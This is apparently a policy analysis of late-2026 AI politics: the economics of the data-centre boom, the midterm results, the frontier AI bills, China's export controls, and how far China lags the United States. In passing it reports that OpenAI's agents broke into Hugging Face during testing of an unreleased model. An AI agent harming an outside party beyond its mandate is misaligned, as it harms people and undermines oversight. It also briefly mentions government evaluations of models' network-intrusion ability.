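On 3 November 2026, five weeks after President Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Many of them had campaigned against data centres. Two days later technology shares had their worst day in nineteen months, and Trump blamed the Democrats. Anyone in Washington who wants to limit AI research now has to consider investors as well as voters. How much investors matter depends partly on how much of the economy relies on AI.

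### Why a huge building boom adds little to GDP

The United States is spending about $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of its GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that this investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

Imports explain most of the gap. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for the import. Spending on data centres had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumes that 75% of the extra was spent on imports. Subtracting those imports, about 1% of GDP, leaves about 0.3%.

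The stock market doubles the effect. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and people who own their shares feel richer and spend more. Furman estimates that, with this spending included, GDP is about 0.6% higher and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower.

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter and business investment at 16.1%, which Richter (2026), in *Our Rate-Hike Economy*, attributes in large part to AI. But Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 points to the first quarter's 2.1% growth, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, according to Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*. AI's net contribution that quarter was therefore at most 0.28 points, about an eighth of the total.

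The White House has protected the AI boom anyway. AI-related goods rose from 15% of American imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, and the administration largely kept its broad tariffs off many of them, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

Borrowing could make a reversal worse than Furman's model implies. Richter lists new debt among the sources of money for AI investment, alongside companies' own cash and share sales. If a company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres failed, its lenders would lose money as well as its shareholders, and the lenders might then lend less to everyone else.

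### What a slowdown would cost the US Treasury

Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion, and the federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax on each dollar of output. As a rough estimate, if the extra construction stopped, GDP would be 0.3% lower, or about $100 billion a year, and the Treasury would lose about $17 billion a year.

If AI shares also lost their gains, their owners would spend less, which would reduce output by another $100 billion and tax revenue by another $17 billion. The Treasury would also collect less tax on share profits. If shares fell by $2 trillion, and owners would otherwise have sold a tenth of that value at a taxable profit within the year, the Treasury would lose $40 billion at a tax rate of 20%. The total loss of tax revenue would be $74 billion, a little over 1% of federal revenue. A collapse of the entire AI share boom would cost much more.

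Furman's model implies that a sudden end to the boom would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after, which is unpleasant but far from a recession. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* quotes a similar estimate from the consultancy Capital Economics that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would cut growth by about 0.1%.

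The loss from slower productivity growth would start small and increase each year. If better models would add half a percentage point a year to output growth and a slowdown halved that, the country would lose about $85 billion of output in the first year, $255 billion in the third and $850 billion in the tenth. By the third year, this loss would exceed the combined $200 billion loss from construction and shares. Builders and shareholders would therefore bear most of the losses from a pause of a year or two, but most of the losses from a ten-year pause would fall on everyone else.

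Nobody knows whether half a point is the right number. Furman calls the current signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far. The US economy therefore depends on further AI research mainly because of what people expect from it.

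The tech trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would bring in an extra $561 billion in federal tax through 2035 by speeding up adoption. The estimate doesn't address limits on AI research, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that it rests on the group's own assumptions.

The effect on construction depends on the kind of limit. A moratorium on data centres would stop new construction directly. A cap on automated AI research would not, because companies could still fill new data centres with customers using existing models. However, investors are funding those data centres partly because they expect much better models. Capital Economics calculates that spending at this level would require the major AI companies to bring in about $2 trillion a year in revenue by the early 2030s, which it considers very unlikely.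 Construction may therefore slow whatever Congress does, and a government that had just limited research would probably be blamed.

### What voters said about AI

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January, and they now have 30 of the 50 governorships, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Much of the swing came from the war in Iran and the price of fuel.

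AI still played a part in the result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Asking voters directly about one subject tends to make it look important, however. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI to slow down, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result.

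Opinion on AI rules is less divided than on most things in Washington. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to an AP report carried by WPXI. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

It is harder to say which limit these people want. The ballot measures were about data centres, which use a town's water and push up its electricity bills. Someone can vote against a data centre without having a view on whether AI should design its successors. A state could also ban new data centres while laboratories continued their research on the chips they already had.

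### Why share prices fell

The Dow Jones index gained more than 1,500 points on Wednesday 4 November, the day after the vote (ABC News, *Dow closes up 1,500 points as Democrats take control of Congress*, 2026). On Thursday the Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.56%. The market lost more than $2 trillion (NPR, *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, 2026).

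Fear of new rules is the obvious explanation, and there is decent evidence for it. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised to halt new data centres in a state that is one of their fastest-growing markets. Hindustan Times' *How Democrats' US midterm victory triggered a global tech stock rout* reports, from industry data, that around 40% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States was in states whose newly elected Democratic governors had promised to stop or pause construction. Chip makers would lose most from a halt, and their shares fell hardest. Their main American index dropped more than 12%, while the Dow Jones dropped 3.4%, according to 정 (2026), *美 민주당 승리에 AI 규제 우려 확산⋯나스닥 5.5% 급락*.

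But investors already knew on Wednesday, when they were buying, who had won Congress. NPR's explanation is that they were relieved at first to have a clear result and then thought about what it meant. They had also doubted for months whether AI spending would pay off, and on 29 October The New York Times had reported that American officials suspected a former executive of a large Nvidia customer of being a Chinese intelligence asset. When investors are nervous, modest news can cause a large fall in prices. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the affair on 12 November, and no new AI law was involved.

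Expected curbs on data centres probably explain the timing of the fall in share prices and why it hit chip makers hardest, though older doubts may account for much of its size. The fall is less clearly linked to limits on research. That day, a post by Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was circulating widely. It called for "a pause on advanced AI development" on the new Congress's first day, according to *Dow Jones, S&P 500 plummet as Democrats vow to halt AI* in The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet. But the strategists quoted in the news talked mostly about construction.

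### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft bill would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

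| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A licence for each advanced model | Binding government standards |
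| Power to block | Dangerous models | Any release without approval | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Power over the pace of capabilities | No direct power | No direct power | Limits on growth in capabilities or on what goes into development |

The MONITOR Act mainly limits access, since a company needs approval to release a model but not to train one. The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. The version introduced in July let the commerce secretary suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been an emergency limit on research. Trahan's rewrite adds audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

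Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could also cap inputs such as computing power, which a company can measure before a training run, whereas nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it exists. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so a company could not avoid the test by not releasing its best model.

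The bill would make developers liable when their models harm an outsider by doing something unintended, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face in July. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties for breaking the rules.

The bill's weakness is that most of it would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the delayed parts would begin in July 2028, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated their research by 2028. Companies would also have a reason to do as much of the restricted work as they could before the limit took effect.

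Much may depend on exemptions. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions none for defence or scientific research in any of the three bills. If the final text exempted military work, as the European AI Act does, a laboratory might continue its fastest research under a Pentagon contract. Otherwise, officials who want every new model within 30 days of release would have to wait for the regulator first. University research is less of a problem. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the threshold for a frontier model as 10²⁶ operations, far more than a university can afford.

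### Sixty votes, and then sixty-seven

A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, because it takes that many to end a filibuster, in which opponents keep debate open indefinitely. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want action.

Trump could then veto the bill. After the election he signed papers at a desk with a red "VETO" hat on it, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong AI bill would get that many, and a bill weak enough to get them might achieve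 little.

Some narrower measures have support from both parties:

- Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both want stricter limits on chip exports to China in the annual defence bill.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.
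- Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks have a bill to help laboratories share information about foreign attempts to copy their models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).
- A bill on electricity costs and building permits, which would protect households from paying for data centres' power, won a procedural vote in the Senate by 73 to 25.

None of the four would slow AI research in the United States. The last is the only one to have shown in a vote that it could survive a veto, and it deals with electricity bills. The chip rules would slow research in China. The Kill Switch Act applies to finished products, and it may not cover the accident that prompted it, OpenAI's break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act applies to systems a company offers to others and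 leaves out incidents during structured testing.

Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the defence bill or a government funding bill. Wiblin suggests using such bills to pay for more staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would be a modest gain, but a regulator without experts could not enforce the SAFE AI Act even if it passed.

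### Investors, voters and California

Charles Lindblom argued that officials drop rules that would frighten investors. His theory fits the White House fairly well. Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market, according to the AP, and he pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang, which they did. The theory fits Congress less well, since the SAFE AI Act gained its Republican sponsor two weeks after the crash and Schiff introduced his licensing bill four weeks after it.

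Investors can punish a government within a day, while voters have to wait for an election. But the fall in share prices on 5 November did less damage than it seemed to, because a loss of share value is not a loss of output, and on Furman's figures the economy would still grow even if the boom completely reversed. Many voters also own AI shares through their pensions, so they could turn against a limit if the fall lasted. They have not yet had to choose between slower AI and smaller savings, and pollsters have mostly asked them about slower AI.

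The strongest proposal to limit research comes from California, which depends on AI companies more than most states do. It taxes the income of their staff and shareholders, and its budget rises and falls with the stock market. This autumn its governor, Gavin Newsom, nevertheless recommended giving the state the power to cap how much computing a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. The plan, which Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, also includes emergency shutdown orders and continuous outside evaluation. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry the plan through, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses of the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

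California would not need Trump's signature to limit AI research. The companies could threaten to leave, but they could hardly move thousands of researchers within a few months. But they could go to court, and Trump has already told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

Wiblin expects that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in would win over two-thirds of Congress. He thinks many of the legislators who then took an interest would know little about AI, and that the public might welcome rules that hurt the companies. The careful thresholds in the SAFE AI Act might then lose out to a simpler demand. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar already have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safeguards in place.

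## China and the states that import their AI

American opponents of a limit on AI research usually point to China, whose laboratories train the models closest to American ones. Whether their argument holds depends on what the Chinese government allows and how much Chinese laboratories rely on American research. Most other countries have no frontier laboratory and must accept what the United States and China decide.

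### What Beijing limits and what it promotes

China's Communist Party censors what its citizens read, so a chatbot that will write about anything is a threat to it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recalled in *China's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, while regulators wrote rules for them. The first approvals were in effect licences. They have since become more like registration, but companies still have to run a long series of tests and submit the results, and they spend most of their testing time on political and social content.

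These rules cover only services offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a model that would fail every test, as long as it does not offer that model to the public. This is largely how a party that fears uncontrolled information can also fund AI research. Censors judge what a finished model tells people, and a company can train the model to refuse. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes the 2023 regulation, which commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster writes that officials know the two aims can conflict but insist on both.

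Open-weight models strain this arrangement. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Chinese laboratories release most of their best models this way, which has won them users worldwide. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model had reached the threshold for training operations, and the largest had used about a fifth as many. Four had passed the parameter threshold.

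Foreigners could still use the controlled models through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule takes effect. In the meantime, companies must register such exports, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry told reporters it wanted to keep AI under human control and stop attackers from using it against infrastructure and government systems. The curbs would also protect Chinese companies' trade secrets.

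All of these measures limit access or publication. A Chinese company would need a licence to export a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but the draft would not stop it from training one. The government meanwhile promotes the use of AI almost everywhere else. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that China's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that the country's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. China's AI industries were worth more than one trillion yuan in 2025, and Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) cites a forecast of over 30% growth in 2026.

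Beijing may become stricter once a Chinese model can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, four writers gave odds for three responses: free release, early access for ministries and trusted companies, or secrecy. Two thought early access most likely, one thought it as likely as free release, and one expected secrecy. None of the three involves stopping the research.

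### What Xi and Trump have agreed

Xi Jinping, China's president, visited the White House on 24 September 2026 and said that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should keep it under human control and work together against its misuse (Global Times, *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). That official account mentions no slowdown. In Shanghai in July, he had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (ECNS, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026), which reads as a complaint about American chip controls.

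President Trump wrote on the day of the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *Trump's no 'guardrails' to Xi 'human control'*. Xi did not say so publicly, but he has not offered to slow Chinese research either.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have concentrated on measures against accidents and misuse that don't require either side to give up research. In May the presidents agreed to start an official dialogue, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep the strongest models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed on a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before a third meeting in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would let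 each side warn the other of serious incidents and share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

### Would Chinese laboratories slow down too?

An article in ChinaTalk compares the United States and China to cyclists, because a rider close behind the leader meets less wind, whereas the race argument treats them as separate runners. Chinese laboratories train models on the output of American models, a method called distillation. They also copy proven techniques, buy training data for less a few months after American companies have paid full price, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

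ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the observed gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and most other estimates are close to that. ChinaTalk then compares this with the gap that would be expected from the two countries' chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. By this estimate, China is six to seven months behind when it can follow American work, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not.

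These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an American slowdown would shrink the lead. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Suppose Washington made American laboratories halve the computing power they use for research. Their advantage would fall from 16 times to 8 times, and the lead it produces from 13 months to 9.75. If Chinese laboratories still won back half of the lead by following, the visible gap would shrink from 6.5 months to about 4.9. If they still won back the full 6.5 months, it would shrink to 3.25. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. A cut of three-quarters would be riskier, because on the second assumption it would leave no gap.

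If American laboratories stopped completely, Chinese ones would soon have no new American work to follow. They would need about 13 months of their own progress to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, twice as long as the present gap implies. The AI Futures Project's estimate, which Gan used to model a regulator's choices, is similar, at about a year.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep building models but hold each one for an extra six months of testing before release. Chinese laboratories then have to wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, so the real gap between them stays about the same and might widen. But the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities, since a company could use its unreleased model to build the next one. The Pentagon, which wants every new model within 30 days of release, would also have to wait longer for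 each one.

The estimate rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The figure of 3.25 months per doubling comes from a period when people did most of the research, so the Americans could lose ground much faster if their laboratories gave up automated AI research and Chinese ones adopted it. The distillation figure relies on limited evidence, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following somewhat higher, and would add about two months to the American lead because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

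American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, Chinese laboratories will fall further behind without any American slowdown. Coding is the hardest skill to protect, because customers can see a coding agent's actions even when the company hides its reasoning, and copiers can run tests to check the code they copy. Coding is also most of the work in AI research, and the skill in which Chinese models come closest to American ones.

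Since 19 November, a new US rule has restricted certain overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. IFP estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If China lost all the rented computing, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, equivalent to a little over a month on the scale above. Some companies would suffer far more. Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres, and its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart, according to a person familiar with the company cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

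Better estimates may not change minds in Washington. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody had a clear answer and that American policy implies a larger lead is always better. If no lead is ever large enough, policymakers who accept the race argument will reject any limit on research, however far behind China falls.

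### The case against an agreement

Some American analysts think any treaty would be worse than a race. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants a treaty because it is behind and intends to cheat. They write that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty after the First World War and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. The Soviet germ weapons programme, which grew after Moscow signed a ban with no inspectors, also supports their argument.

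They also doubt that anyone could check, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the essay containing this argument. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, software and trained people.

This is a strong argument against a treaty on what models may be used for. It is weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, because Dodge and Hochberg see chips as the United States' leverage over China. Their policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They describe smugglers who allegedly disguised the destination of servers sold through Singapore, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If officials cannot trace chips, some will get past a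 policy of denial, for the same reason that some would get past a treaty. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which both customs officers and a treaty's inspectors could use.

It is also unclear whether a slowdown on both sides would favour China. On ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese programme that cheated would advance more slowly than it does now, because it would have less American work to copy. It could still overtake the United States if the agreement lasted long enough.

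### What inspectors could check

A delay in release would be the easiest limit to verify, since anyone can see when a company publishes a model. Chip tracking could locate many Nvidia chips but not Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Tracking will reveal less about Chinese companies' training if they move more of it to Huawei chips.

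Satellite photographs of data centres don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a confident estimate of China's total AI computing power, and that a state could hide a secret model among the many companies training and running AI. Hiding the people working on it would be harder, because China has few star researchers and they know one another.

A data centre looks the same from outside whatever work it is doing, so inspectors would need the records inside. If the two governments let inspectors in, they could check that declared sites were keeping to a cap on training, but they could not rule out a hidden project.

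### States that buy their AI

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to a 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use this figure in *Sovereign by necessity?* to explain why most states cannot simply build their own models. The cost of training a frontier model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that budgets for a model matching today's best would need 8 to 43 times as much money to match the best model three years later.

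The June order showed these states how quickly they could lose a model. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning or compensation. Washington had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a customer's usual plans for a supplier's failure do not help in such a case, because the supplier has not failed and cannot fix the problem. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

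Europe once depended in a similar way on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, and Russia and China built theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A state that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to keep paying for research at the pace of the leaders, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation system stays useful for decades.

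Joining the American or Chinese camp is cheaper. India entered Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI models, in February 2026. In July Xi launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses over five years. But the June order cut off America's closest allies along with everyone else, so membership does not guarantee access.

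Open models offer more protection, because nobody can withdraw a file that a ministry has already copied to its own computers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. The best open models are capable but still behind the best closed ones. British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 try to break into a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the task once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

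A downloaded model protects a state that depends on existing AI, but not one that depends on further research, because China's draft controls could block the next version. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models already face uncertainty over future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several partial protections: negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computers to run models, open models in reserve, shared regional projects and better basic computer security. Most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched software.

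Importing states can gain or lose from a foreign limit, depending on whether it restricts existing models or research. Suppose the pensions ministry that saves $400 million a year with AI is in an importing state. If a foreign order cut off all its models for 18 days, the length of the June shutdown, the ministry would lose about $20 million. If a foreign limit on research halved the yearly gain from better models, from $40 million to $20 million, it would lose the same amount in the first year. The research limit would cost more in later years, but the ministry could plan for it and keep using its existing models.

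States that import AI would share any safety benefits of a limit on research without paying for the inspectors. They would also have more time to install existing AI systems. Poorer countries might still object, since Jones's model implies that people with little to spend should accept more danger in return for growth. The United States and China would not have to consult them.

Limits on access are worse for importers, because attackers ignore them. A criminal who steals or copies a model can use it to attack a hospital whose defenders have lost access to comparable models. Woodward and Rogoyski expect importing states to fall behind in computer security even if they do nothing wrong.

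A few importers have more power than the 90% figure implies. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. Either could slow frontier research in both producing countries by withholding its products, but doing so would also damage its own industry and its relations with Washington.

### Human control of weapons

The US and Chinese governments have found it easiest to agree on how to use AI in war. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, extended the principle to all military decisions made with AI. Neither government included the Shenzhen agreement in a written statement.

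Both armed forces want AI because it makes decisions faster, and a person who has to approve every decision slows them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought an advantage by acting faster than its enemies. He warned that unless the two sides define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A commander who approves a list of targets in seconds would still satisfy the Shenzhen agreement as Bessent described it.
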